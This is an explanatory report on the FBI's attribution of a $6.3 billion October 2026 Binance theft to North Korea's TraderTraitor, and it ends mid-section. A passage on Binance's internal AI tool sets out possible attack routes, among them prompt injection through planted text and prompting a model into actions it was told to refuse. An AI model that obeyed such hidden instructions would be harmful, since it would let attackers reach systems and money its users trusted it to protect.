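# The FBI's attribution of the October 2026 Binance theft to North Korea

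## Binance, the theft and the hackers called TraderTraitor

On Thursday 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Two days later, on Saturday 31 October, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) blamed North Korea and named TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking operation that it also holds responsible for the previous record theft, of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 (ABC News, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, 2026). North Korea has denied any part in the theft, calling the accusation "a trite provocation" (ABC News, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe*, 2026).

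### How an exchange holds and moves coins

A cryptocurrency's balances are recorded on a public list called the blockchain, and thousands of computers keep identical copies of it. Each balance belongs to an address, a string of letters and digits with no name attached. People buy and sell coins through companies called exchanges, such as Binance, and many leave their coins there afterwards. Binance records what each customer is owed in its own books and holds the coins at addresses it controls. If a thief empties those addresses, Binance still owes its customers the same amount. Binance said it would make up the loss from company money and two reserve funds, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Selected Crypto Withdrawals After $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026).

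Customers expect to withdraw at any hour, so an exchange keeps part of its holdings in hot wallets, accounts with a permanent connection to the internet. The rest can stay in cold wallets, which are safer but slower to use because they go online only when their owner moves funds. The hackers who stole from Binance on 29 October emptied hot wallets.

The owner of coins moves them by signing the transfer with a private key, a very large secret number that matches the coins' address. A program combines the key with the details of the transfer (how much, from where, to where) to produce a signature, another number. Anyone can check that the signature came from the right key, but can't use it to work out the key. The computers that maintain the blockchain check only the signature and the balance, not who made the transfer.

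At a large exchange, an internal signing service approves withdrawals when requests reach it through the proper channels. A thief can therefore get the service to sign a withdrawal that no customer requested, without stealing the key. Binance's early account suggests that this happened. The company said it had found no evidence of a leaked key, and its preliminary findings were that hackers had used an employee's laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit*.

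A bank that spots a fraudulent payment can sometimes reverse it, because it and the receiving bank can correct their own records. Nobody has that authority on a large blockchain. Once the network has recorded a validly signed transfer and built further records on top of it, undoing it would mean persuading most of the network to adopt a different history. Ethereum's users did this once, in 2016, and split their network in two. Binance's own blockchain has few enough operators that they could halt it in 2022, after a hacker created 2 million coins out of nothing. The hacker still got away with more than $100 million, according to Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Without this kind of intervention, the victim depends on the thief sending the coins back.

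The issuers of some coins can freeze them. Tether, the company that issues the dollar-tracking token USDT, can add an address to a blocklist in its software, after which the USDT at that address cannot move. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer and no such list, so they stay movable until somebody deposits them with an exchange or another company that can lock the account. Radcliffe lists both kinds among the stolen Binance coins, including 612.7 million USDT and 18,270 bitcoin. The FBI saw the thieves converting their takings mainly into ether, as one would expect given that no issuer can freeze it.

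Besides having stolen coins frozen, thieves risk having them traced, since everyone can read a blockchain. A mixer such as Tornado Cash makes tracing harder. Many people pay equal amounts into a common pool, and each later withdraws to a fresh address using a mathematical proof that they paid in, without revealing which payment was theirs. Thieves also use decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which software on the blockchain handles trading and lending, often with no company behind it that could turn a customer away. When the FBI asked the industry, including DeFi services, to block the stolen coins, several platforms answered that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone from making transactions, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

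### What an attribution is

The attribution of a cyberattack is a public statement of who carried it out, and it can be very short. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI named the country, the sum, the date and its label for the activity, then described what the thieves were doing with the coins.

Such a statement usually rests on three kinds of evidence. One is what the intruders leave in the victim's systems: malicious files, the addresses of the servers those files contact, and logs of who signed in and when. In April 2022, for example, US agencies published their analysis of a set of fake cryptocurrency apps. The apps had different names and websites, but several contained a function called UpdateCheckSync, which appeared to check for an update but actually downloaded malware. An unusual feature shared in this way suggests a common author, but it can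 mislead, because hackers copy one another's tools and can plant someone else's. Investigators may have less of this evidence than usual in the Binance case. The company's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attacker had used a self-destruct mechanism that wiped tools and traces along the way, according to Greig.

The second kind of evidence is the money trail, the only kind that outsiders can check themselves. Tracing companies follow stolen coins from address to address and look for commingling, where the coins are mixed with the proceeds of an earlier theft. This suggests that the same people control both. But thieves can hire others to move their coins, so the trail may lead to a launderer instead of the thief.

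Governments and companies also have intelligence that they keep to themselves, such as intercepted messages or a view into the attackers' own machines, because publishing it would tell the target how they got it. They describe it publicly only in general terms. TRM Labs, a tracing company that blamed TraderTraitor a day before the FBI did, said it relied on "on-chain and off-chain intelligence". Anyone can look up the on-chain part. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven governments run, wrote in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) that earlier in the month of the Bybit theft, a TraderTraitor hacker had gathered information about Bybit's wallet supplier and examined the address that the group later robbed. A blockchain would not show that activity. The footnote cites only "MSMT Participating State information", meaning that it came from one of the eleven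 governments, which is not named.

These strands are not always independent. In January 2025, the *Joint Statement on Cryptocurrency Thefts by the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, issued by the United States, Japan and the Republic of Korea, separately listed two thefts that the United States and the Republic of Korea attributed to North Korea "based on detailed industry analysis". A government that agrees with a tracing company may therefore be repeating the company's findings. Attributions also differ in how specific they are. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team lists 40 thefts from January 2024 to September 2025 as North Korean, but names no group for eight of them.

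The FBI's attribution is not a criminal charge, and no judge or jury tests it. An indictment accuses particular people of particular crimes, which prosecutors then have to prove in court. American prosecutors have indicted North Korean hackers, including Rim Jong Hyok in July 2024 over ransomware attacks on US hospitals.

Sanctions are legal orders that freeze the property of a listed person or organization and forbid others to do business with it. The United States, Japan and South Korea have each sanctioned the Lazarus Group, the umbrella name that usually includes TraderTraitor. The FBI's statement of 31 October asked companies to block certain addresses, but an attribution alone cannot compel them to do so. It can still help enforce existing sanctions, because an exchange that knows whose coins it is handling can no longer claim ignorance.

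### TraderTraitor and its other names

The FBI, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and the U.S. Treasury first described TraderTraitor on 18 April 2022. Their advisory, *TraderTraitor* (2022), used the name for a set of malicious apps, not yet for the hackers who spread them. The apps posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or predicting its price, and reached victims through messages about well-paid jobs. The advisory called the hackers by names then common in the security industry: Lazarus Group, APT38, BlueNoroff and Stardust Chollima.

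The name TraderTraitor first referred to the software, but it has since also been used, inconsistently, for the hackers who use it. In December 2024, the *Alert* on a theft from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, issued by Japan's National Police Agency, the FBI and DC3 (a cybercrime centre in the US Defense Department), described TraderTraitor as a set of hackers within the Lazarus Group. In January 2025, the American, Japanese and South Korean governments again listed TraderTraitor as malware. In February 2025, the FBI's Bybit notice used the name for a "specific North Korean malicious cyber activity".

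Security companies each group together attacks that look alike in their own data and give the group a name. Microsoft uses Jade Sleet, Google's Mandiant uses UNC4899 and Palo Alto Networks uses Slow Pisces. All three correspond roughly to TraderTraitor, but they may not cover exactly the same attacks because the companies have different customers and see different attacks.

APT38 and Lazarus Group are broader names than TraderTraitor. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, analysts once used APT38, or BlueNoroff, for all the activity of a team that North Korea set up to steal cryptocurrency. They now think the label covered two groups, TraderTraitor and a less sophisticated relative called CryptoCore. Lazarus Group includes those two as well as Citrine Sleet and Temp.Hermit, which the Monitoring Team connects with the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The Monitoring Team complains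 that people apply "Lazarus" loosely to almost any North Korean hackers, and Radcliffe and others use TraderTraitor for a whole campaign. Blockworks' *FBI flags imminent sale of $40M in stolen crypto funds*, which reported an earlier FBI warning, presented TraderTraitor, Lazarus Group and APT38 as three names for the same thing.

Within a day of the Binance theft, one investigator had blamed Lazarus and another TraderTraitor. The two attributions don't conflict. The second is more specific, which also makes it easier to get wrong. The sanctions monitors contradict themselves in places on this kind of detail. In their table of thefts, they attribute the June 2024 robbery of the Turkish exchange BTCTurk to TraderTraitor. In their text, citing a private company, they attribute a BTCTurk theft that year to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign firms under false identities.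 They blame North Korea in both places, but different groups within it.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team places TraderTraitor in the 110 Research Institute, part of the 3rd Bureau of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. The monitoring team says the agency formed its cryptocurrency team between 2016 and 2017, after other units had profited from hacking banks. One member government thinks that Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, probably has a direct line to the hacking units for major operations. Some of this account rests on work by security companies and a 2023 UN report. The cryptocurrency team's history and the remark about Kim come only from member governments, so outsiders have to take them on trust.

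### Why North Korea steals cryptocurrency

UN sanctions cut North Korea off from most ordinary ways of earning foreign currency, and the Security Council tightened them sharply in 2016 and 2017. Around 2017, as its economy worsened, the state turned to cryptocurrency, a young industry with a lot of money and weak security.

Until 2024, a UN panel of experts, with Russian and Chinese members, reported on how North Korea evaded sanctions. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal that March, and eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to fill the gap. Its members are the United States and countries friendly to it, so its conclusions may be biased, though it says it checked its material against several sources.

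By its figures, stolen cryptocurrency made up about a third of North Korea's foreign-currency revenue in 2024. The thefts and arms sales to Russia together made up most of the country's foreign earnings, and probably raised them above their level before the sanctions of 2016 and 2017. The one-third share is something of an upper estimate, because it values the coins at the moment of theft and does not subtract what the thieves lose in laundering them or converting them to cash.

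The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team concludes that the money pays for purchases abroad and for North Korea's nuclear and ballistic missile programmes. In its most tangible examples, North Korean officials used stablecoins, tokens that track an ordinary currency, in deals involving military equipment and raw materials such as copper, which goes into munitions. The wider claim about weapons rests partly on how state budgets work, since revenue from one source frees up money from another. The team says the hackers had converted everything they took from Bybit into ordinary money by September 2025. In January 2026, the US State Department estimated that thefts in the three months after the report came to a further $400 million, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

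This kind of motive makes North Korea a natural suspect in any very large theft, so it doesn't help establish which thefts North Korea committed. But it does show the stakes of the Binance case. When they were stolen, the coins were worth more than twice the $2.8 billion that the monitors had counted for all North Korean thefts in the previous 21-month reporting period.

### Timeline, 29 October to 3 November 2026

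- 29 October: Hackers empty Binance hot wallets of about $6.3 billion.
- 30 October: Binance confirms that hackers stole more than $6 billion.
- 30 October: TRM Labs blames TraderTraitor, with what it calls high confidence.
- 31 October: The FBI says North Korea was responsible and names TraderTraitor. It is already Sunday 1 November in Seoul when The Korea Times publishes *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026), which may help explain why some coverage dates the statement to November.
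- 31 October: Binance promises to reimburse customers in full.
- 1 November: Binance reopens selected withdrawals.
- 2 November: Kim Yo Jong, a senior party official and Kim Jong Un's sister, signs a statement condemning the US accusation.
- 3 November: North Korean state media report her statement, according to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026).
- 3 November: Binance's target date for publishing proof of reserves, figures meant to show that it holds the coins it owes its customers.

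## What the FBI said and what it left out

The FBI published its attribution as a cyber alert on its website on Saturday 31 October 2026. *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* (Muncaster, 2026) called it a "brief statement". The FBI said little about who had robbed Binance and wrote mostly about what the thieves were doing with the money, what they would probably do next, and which addresses companies should block.

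### The alert, claim by claim

In the opening sentence, which The Korea Times quoted, the FBI said North Korea "was responsible for the theft of more than $6 billion in virtual assets". The figure is a rounded minimum. Binance put its loss at about $6.34 billion, and TRM Labs at $6.36 billion. The FBI dated the theft "on or about October 29, 2026", a stock phrase in American legal writing that leaves the exact time open. "Responsible" is also imprecise. It could describe a theft that North Korean officers planned and carried out alone, or one in which they paid outsiders to do part of the work.

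The FBI then named TraderTraitor. It tied the attack to "malicious cyber activity" by the hackers who had robbed Bybit, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). Naming a specific group makes the accusation easier to test than one against North Korea in general. If the same people robbed both exchanges, tracing companies might find that funds from the two thefts were mixed, and investigators might find related malware. Investigators could also compare a theft more recent than Bybit's. The FBI blames TraderTraitor for taking nearly $300 million from the cryptocurrency company KelpDAO in April 2026, as Greig reported.

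Next, the FBI said that it and two partners had "observed TraderTraitor actors converting stolen assets primarily into Ethereum". The partners were the Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, and IRS Criminal Investigation, part of the US tax agency. Radcliffe took this to mean that the three agencies investigated the theft together. They may have, but here the FBI credits its partners only with helping to track the assets after the theft.

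Outsiders can check the conversion on the blockchain, and the FBI's description is largely accurate. The thieves were converting coins mainly into ether, but they had left a large part of the haul as it was. Muncaster gives figures from Elliptic, a tracing company, for the stolen coins that no issuer could freeze. These included about 584,000 ether, worth $1.32 billion, and 18,327 bitcoin, worth $1.42 billion. The thieves had originally taken 18,270 bitcoin, so they had probably converted little of it. Another $439 million in three other currencies had not moved.

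Whether TraderTraitor's own people were converting the coins is harder to check. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen coins to Chinese money launderers almost immediately. He said people who think they are following North Koreans are "actually just watching Chinese launderers at work". If he is right, the FBI either was mistaken about who was moving the coins or used "TraderTraitor actors" to include hired launderers. It could still be right about who broke into Binance.

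The FBI expected the thieves to continue laundering the stolen coins through DeFi and instant swap services, which quickly exchange one cryptocurrency for another, often without requiring an account. It listed addresses that held stolen coins and asked companies to block transactions "with or derived from" the addresses being used for laundering.

The words "derived from" make this a much bigger request, because an exchange would have to trace incoming coins back through every address they had passed through and check whether any was on the FBI's list. Blockchain analytics firms do this tracing for exchanges, and the FBI included them in its request. Anyone can create a new address in seconds, so a list of addresses soon goes out of date. Elliptic warned that "static lists won't catch it", because an address that passes a check can receive stolen coins a few hours later.

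The FBI also addressed two kinds of technical operator. THORNode operators run the computers behind THORChain, a network that swaps coins between blockchains without a company handling the trades. RPC node operators run servers that pass transactions from people's wallets to a blockchain. Neither group normally knows who its users are, so the FBI's request was quite unlike their usual work.

The FBI also asked anyone with information about the theft or the laundering to contact a field office or its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It was still collecting evidence when it announced its conclusion.

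### The Secret Service's message

The Secret Service also blamed TraderTraitor in its own message that weekend and urged the industry to stop the laundering, Greig reported. It said that within minutes of the attack it had worked with cryptocurrency companies and the Justice Department to "identify and freeze a significant portion of stolen cryptocurrency". Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder and former chief executive, also credited US agencies with helping to trace and freeze the coins.

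The times that prosecutors later gave in court allow a partial check of "within minutes". According to The Korea Daily's *Binance Hack* (2026), the hackers moved $780 million in USDC, a dollar-tracking token from the American company Circle, to one of their addresses at 20:41 UTC on 29 October. They sent another $43 million there 18 minutes later. Circle blocked the address that day, with all 823 million tokens still in it. Circle's software also prevents payments into a blocked address, so Circle must have acted after the second transfer. "Within minutes" is therefore slightly generous for this address, though the response was still fast.

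The quick freeze doesn't help identify the thieves, since a company can block stolen coins without knowing who stole them. The Secret Service's agreement with the FBI is only weak confirmation, because the two agencies were working on the case together, probably from much of the same material.

### What the FBI did not publish

Muncaster, Greig, Radcliffe, ABC News and The Korea Times all described the alert in some detail, but none reported a confidence level, forensic evidence of the break-in, the reasoning behind the conclusion or the name of a suspect. The alert could have included a technical appendix that all five left out, but it is much less likely that they all left out a suspect's name.

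Intelligence analysts often grade their judgements as low, moderate or high confidence, and TRM Labs claimed high confidence when it blamed TraderTraitor. The FBI said that North Korea was responsible without giving a confidence level. It did the same for Bybit, so the omission may reflect how it writes such notices rather than complete certainty.

The missing traces matter more to other exchanges, which could have used them to search their own systems for the same intruders. The FBI, CISA and U.S. Treasury published such traces for the fake trading apps in 2022. The Binance alert, as the five outlets described it, identified coins that exchanges should refuse but gave them no way to check whether the same hackers were already inside their networks. They had reason to worry, because another exchange, Bitget, had accused North Korean hackers of stealing more than $387 million from it in October.

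The FBI may have had little to publish after two days, especially since the attackers had wiped many of their tools. It may also have passed details to companies privately. Brett Leatherman, operations director of the FBI's Cyber Branch, later said the bureau had moved quickly to "share critical information" with cryptocurrency companies, but he did not say what the information was.

ABC News reported that the FBI's investigation had "found" TraderTraitor converting the coins. That finding concerns what happened after the theft, and it depends on the FBI already knowing who the thieves were. The FBI could have identified them by recognising an address, a piece of malware or an intercepted message, but nothing in the reported text points to one of these over the others.

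Journalists used other sources to supply what the FBI left out. Radcliffe took a minute-by-minute account of the theft from TRM Labs and an account of a compromised laptop from Binance. ABC News mentioned several cryptocurrency experts who thought the theft looked North Korean. Kathryn Westmore, director of financial crime at the trade body UK Finance, told *Newsweek* the day before the alert that she believed North Korea was behind the theft. Any of them may be right, but readers of the coverage can easily think that the FBI published these details to support its conclusion.

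The FBI did not name any hackers, military unit or launderers. It could in principle recognise the theft as TraderTraitor's work from the methods used, without knowing which people carried it out.

### How the Bybit and DMM Bitcoin statements compare

The FBI's Binance alert closely resembles its earlier notice on Bybit. Hackers robbed Bybit on 21 February 2025, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea on 26 February (Reuters, *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack*, 2025). Both times the FBI said that North Korea "was responsible", gave a rounded sum and an "on or about" date, and used the TraderTraitor label. It then used almost the same words to describe the laundering, predict more of it and ask companies to block addresses.

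The differences are small and mostly reflect how the thieves moved the money. In the Bybit case they had converted some of the coins to bitcoin and spread them over thousands of addresses, whereas in the Binance case they favoured ether. The FBI addressed its Bybit request to bridges, services that move value between blockchains, and didn't single out THORNode operators.

The Bybit notice lists 51 Ethereum addresses that the FBI described as "operated by or closely connected to" TraderTraitor. That wording could include addresses that belong to somebody else, such as a launderer. Like the Binance alert, the notice includes no confidence level, malware details, names of individuals or explanation of how the FBI knew.

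A notice can be based on solid evidence even if it includes little of it. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team later described TraderTraitor's preparations for the Bybit theft. If its account is accurate, at least one government had information that the FBI's notice did not mention.

The statement on the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin took much longer to appear and was more detailed. Hackers stole $308 million from the exchange in late May 2024. The FBI (2024), the Pentagon's cybercrime centre and Japan's National Police Agency did not attribute the theft until 23 December, by which time the exchange had shut down. They said the break-in began in late March, when a fake recruiter approached an employee of Ginco, DMM's wallet-software supplier. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto’s DMM* (2024) quotes the passage, which also names the website where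 the two made contact and describes how the malicious script was disguised.

The three agencies also listed the names security companies use for the hackers and said the hackers tend to approach several employees of one company at the same time. The Hacker News' *Bitcoin Heist* (2024) quotes both points. The Binance alert did not include this kind of information, which an employer could use to warn its staff.

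| Theft | Date of theft | Time to attribution | What the FBI disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMM Bitcoin, $308 million | Late May 2024 | Nearly seven months | How the break-in began, and the hackers' usual methods |
| Bybit, about $1.5 billion | 21 February 2025 | Five days | 51 addresses and a description of the laundering |
| Binance, about $6.3 billion | 29 October 2026 | Two days | A list of addresses and a description of the laundering |

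Even the DMM statement is more an account of events than a proof. The agencies called the recruiter "a North Korean cyber actor" without explaining how they knew who was behind the false profile. A detailed account is still more useful than a bare accusation because other people can contradict it. Ginco could have denied the approach, and security companies could compare the script with others they had seen.

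### Why the FBI published so soon

The FBI wrote the Binance alert for companies that might be about to receive stolen coins. A compliance officer at an exchange needs a reason to hold a customer's deposit and a list to check it against. Both are most useful in the first few days, before the thieves swap the coins for others or spread them too widely to follow. If the FBI had waited seven months, as it did with DMM Bitcoin, the list would have been nearly useless.

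Exchanges would be right to block the coins at the listed addresses even if the thieves turned out to be a criminal gang from another country, because the coins came from Binance either way. Anyone can confirm that on the blockchain. Naming North Korea mainly adds the pressure of US sanctions.

The success of the freezes therefore isn't evidence for the attribution. Companies could block billions of dollars by relying on the FBI's list without adding any proof that North Korea was responsible.

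The FBI may have needed only two days to name North Korea because it was already watching these hackers, or because they had reused addresses that it knew from Bybit. It may also have relied on tracing companies, as TRM Labs had named the same group a day earlier. The FBI would have a great deal to lose by wrongly accusing a government over the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and it has access to intelligence that outsiders can't see. Those are decent reasons to trust its conclusion, but the alert gives readers almost nothing they could use to judge the evidence independently.

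### Court filings, charges and sanctions since the alert

On 12 November, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* that US authorities had frozen more than $2.7 billion. A US court had authorised the seizure or restraint of more than $1.2 billion of that, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026).

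The Justice Department also disrupted the infrastructure behind a hacking campaign called FaceStealer at about this time. TechRadar says that the two actions seem to be unrelated, though its headline, *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers*, could give the impression that investigators had seized the tools used in the Binance theft.

On 23 November the Justice Department asked a federal court in Washington to order the forfeiture of part of the frozen money, which would transfer its ownership to the government. The complaint covers about 1.167 billion USDC at 36 addresses, including the 823 million that Circle blocked on the day of the theft. These coins were already under a restraining order that the government had requested, according to Zengin Okay's *ABD, Binance saldırısında çalınan 1,1 milyar dolarlık kripto varlığın geri alınması için* (2026), which cites the department's announcement.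 Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that Circle has agreed to create replacement tokens if prosecutors win.

The prosecutors' complaint gave more detail than the FBI's alert. According to The Korea Daily, prosecutors traced the break-in to two fake job interviews with a Binance engineer in September, followed by a coding assignment that contained malware. But they took this account from Binance, which had done its own investigation and considered this the most likely route. Nothing in The Korea Daily's report ties the interviewers to North Korea. Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, says the attribution rests on "federal investigative assessments and private blockchain analysis", which gives little indication of the specific evidence.

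The Justice Department has used a forfeiture case to publish details of North Korean hacks before. In August 2020, its *United States Files Complaint to Forfeit 280 Cryptocurrency Accounts* described two exchange thefts and the Chinese traders who laundered the proceeds. The Binance complaint might therefore lead to further disclosures as the case proceeds.

The civil forfeiture case may never test the attribution. In such a case, the government sues the property, not a person, and has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. To win these coins, prosecutors mainly have to show that they came from theft or money laundering, and may not have to prove who stole them. If nobody contests the case, the judge can decide it on the government's written account. North Korea, which denies any involvement, is unlikely to claim the money.

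Officials from several agencies repeated the accusation when they announced the complaint. According to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), "North Korean actors" obtained the coins through crime. Leatherman and Todd Bratz, a Secret Service official, spoke mostly about how fast their agencies had traced and frozen the coins. None of these remarks adds evidence about who broke in.

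None of the outlets that covered the November announcements reported criminal charges over the theft. American prosecutors sometimes keep an indictment secret until they can make an arrest, so a grand jury could already have indicted someone.

There have also been no reports of new sanctions over the Binance theft. The closest in time came on 28 October, the day before the theft, when the Treasury sanctioned Russians and North Koreans over North Korea's separate IT-worker scheme. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reported that two of the Russians had each allegedly laundered about $3.5 million, a small fraction of the amount stolen from Binance.

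## How Binance says the attackers got in and took the money

The FBI's alert did not explain how the hackers got into Binance. The fullest account of the break-in is an initial report that Binance (2026) published on 3 November, five days after the theft. Binance traced the attack back to June and found that it passed through the computers of three engineers, whom the report calls A, B and C. The report cites the FBI on who was responsible, so it is not an independent attribution, but readers can compare the methods it describes with those of known North Korean hackers.

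### A tampered download in June

Engineer A worked in Wallet DevOps, part of the team behind Binance's wallet systems. In June 2026 he searched online for a popular AI coding tool and ended up installing a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software on Macs. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a person familiar with the incident said the hackers had advertised their copy, and the ad appeared above the real Homebrew in the search results.

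Binance's security team noticed the anomaly, replaced the computer and changed all the related passwords and keys. By then the hackers had learned what Engineer A did and who worked with him on the wallets. This was valuable because only a limited number of Binance's engineers have direct access to wallets, according to the same person.

Binance treats the June infection as the first stage of the October theft, but where it describes the infection, it doesn't explain how it connected the two. An advertisement is an odd way to attack one company, since anyone looking for Homebrew might click on it. Other people had probably come across similar copies of the tampered software, since Binance's report links to a public diary entry about it at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks new malware. The hackers may have been targeting Homebrew users in general and happened to infect a wallet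 engineer. Or another criminal may have run the advertisement and sold them the results, in which case the June malware would be poor evidence of who robbed Binance.

### The fake interviews of Engineer B

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine job-hunting platform. Constantin (2026) reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that Engineer B was looking for a new job. His profile on the platform mentioned his work at Binance, so the hackers could have found him without using anything they had learned in June.

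The supposed project director arranged two interviews. In the first, a person claiming to work in human resources spoke to Engineer B over live video and shared a social media account with him. The account contained personal photos and videos, and Binance believes the aim was to win his trust (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). The second interview was in a chat app, with someone claiming to be the chief executive of a nonexistent company. Near the end, Engineer B was told to download a coding assignment to his work computer.

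Coding assignments are a normal part of applying for a programming job. The applicant downloads a folder of code, sets it up and then starts on the task. The malicious code ran during setup, before Engineer B had any reason to examine it. It replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a version that could contact the attackers' server and carry out their commands.

Binance called this "zero-day malware". A zero-day is usually a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, but Binance seems to mean that the malware was new and disguised well enough for the security software on Engineer B's computer to miss it.

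Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, doubted that training could have prevented the attack. A coding interview normally involves running unfamiliar code, he said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, and "anyone offering a reliable tell is guessing". He advised people to run such code only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so it could profit from worry about fake interviews, but people can follow his advice without buying the software.

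Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra put more of the responsibility on employers. He told Muncaster that companies should expect staff to interview elsewhere on company time, and should control what they can download and run on a work laptop. He conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down. Developers spend much of their day running new code.

Segal also pointed out that an employee who becomes suspicious after such an interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting that he was looking for another job. He suggested that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for this. He did not know whether anyone at Binance had kept quiet for this reason. The attackers could still use Engineer B's computer on 20 October, at least three weeks after the interviews had begun.

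The theft began with a fake recruiter, as the DMM Bitcoin theft did. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts against it in 2026, including fraudulent job interviews and malware disguised as popular developer tools. Michael Barnhart of DTEX told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that Binance was "just getting barraged". The 57 cases make it more plausible that North Korean hackers were behind the attempt that worked, but Binance identified those cases itself and calls them only "suspected". It may have recognised many of them by the same methods, so they are not fully separate evidence.

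### The internal AI tool

On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two more employees, Engineer A and another wallet engineer, Engineer C. It was the second time in five months that they had got into one of Engineer A's computers.

The tool evidently gave the attackers some route from one employee's computer to two others. Many companies now use AI tools that search internal documents, edit shared code and run programs, and these tools need permissions in the company's systems to do so. Neither Binance nor the press has named the tool or the AI model behind it, or said which systems it could reach or what the attackers asked it to do.

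Several different failures would fit Binance's description. The simplest is that the attackers used the tool through Engineer B's account. They controlled his computer, where he may already have been signed in, so their requests would have looked like his. In that case, the AI model could have worked as Binance intended, and the problem would have been a hijacked account, much as if the attackers had used his email to send his colleagues a malicious file.

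The tool may also have had wider permissions than Engineer B did. Suppose he had no access to his colleagues' computers, but the tool could change code or settings that those computers loaded automatically. The attackers could then have told the tool to do things that Engineer B could not do himself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, which predates AI models. It would not require the model to malfunction either, since Binance's mistake would be letting the tool do too much for any employee who asked.

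The model itself may also have failed. AI models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions hidden in the text they are reading, and attackers exploit this weakness through prompt injection. The attackers could have planted text where other engineers' AI assistants would read it. Or they could have used prompts to get the model to take an action that Binance had trained or told it to refuse. The software around the model may instead have had an ordinary flaw, in which case the AI would be almost incidental.

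Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, Muncaster reported. This is weak evidence that permissions were at least part of the problem, because a company would probably tighten them after any attack of this kind. Binance referred to "compromised internal AI tooling", which could mean that the attackers altered the tool or only that they got access to it. There is no public evidence that the model acted against its instructions or was manipulated, so a hijacked account with too much access is the more likely explanation.

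Segal considered the use of the victim's AI the only new element in the attack. He described the rest as classic: a poisoned package manager (Homebrew), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. That is a fair description of the techniques, but the attackers could still have used AI to write the malware or prepare the interviews without leaving any sign of it in Binance's account of the attack.

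Binance said that the attackers used the tool to get onto two more computers, and that they reached the wallets nine days later by other means. Some of the coverage gives the tool a larger role. Constantin wrote that the hackers used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets", and The Jerusalem Post wrote that they used Binance's AI models to carry out the attack.

### From a stolen token to the signing service

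The attackers found a token on Engineer A's computer. A token is a string of characters that a computer system accepts in place of a password, and this one allowed them to deploy containers. A container is a package with a program and everything it needs to run, which engineers can start on a company's servers. With the token, the attackers could run their own program inside Binance's systems, where other programs might treat it as one of Binance's.

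On 29 October, between 17:15 and 19:56, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used the credentials stolen from Engineer A, deployed a container and started a malicious script. Muncaster quotes these times without a time zone. If they are in UTC, like the other times in Binance's report, the attackers finished nine minutes before the first coins moved.

The attackers reached the signing service through the container, a sequence Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) also describes. They could then have transfers signed outside the normal withdrawal process.

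Segal's complaint about an overly broad permission seems fair. A token stored on one engineer's laptop was enough to start a program that could reach the system guarding billions of dollars. Either the attackers got around a requirement that a second employee approve new containers, or Binance had no such requirement, which would be a more basic weakness than anything involving AI. Binance says it is reviewing its "signing policy coverage", which suggests that its rules did not cover everything the service could sign.

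Blockchain records offer some support for this part of the account. Before Binance published its findings, TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* pointed to a compromise of the systems that sign for Binance's hot wallets. TRM had found an unusual kind of authorisation on Ethereum and ordinary signed transfers on nine other networks, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). Someone had produced valid signatures for many wallets within minutes. Stealing each key separately would have been much harder than getting into one system that could sign for all the wallets.

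### Preparations visible on the blockchain

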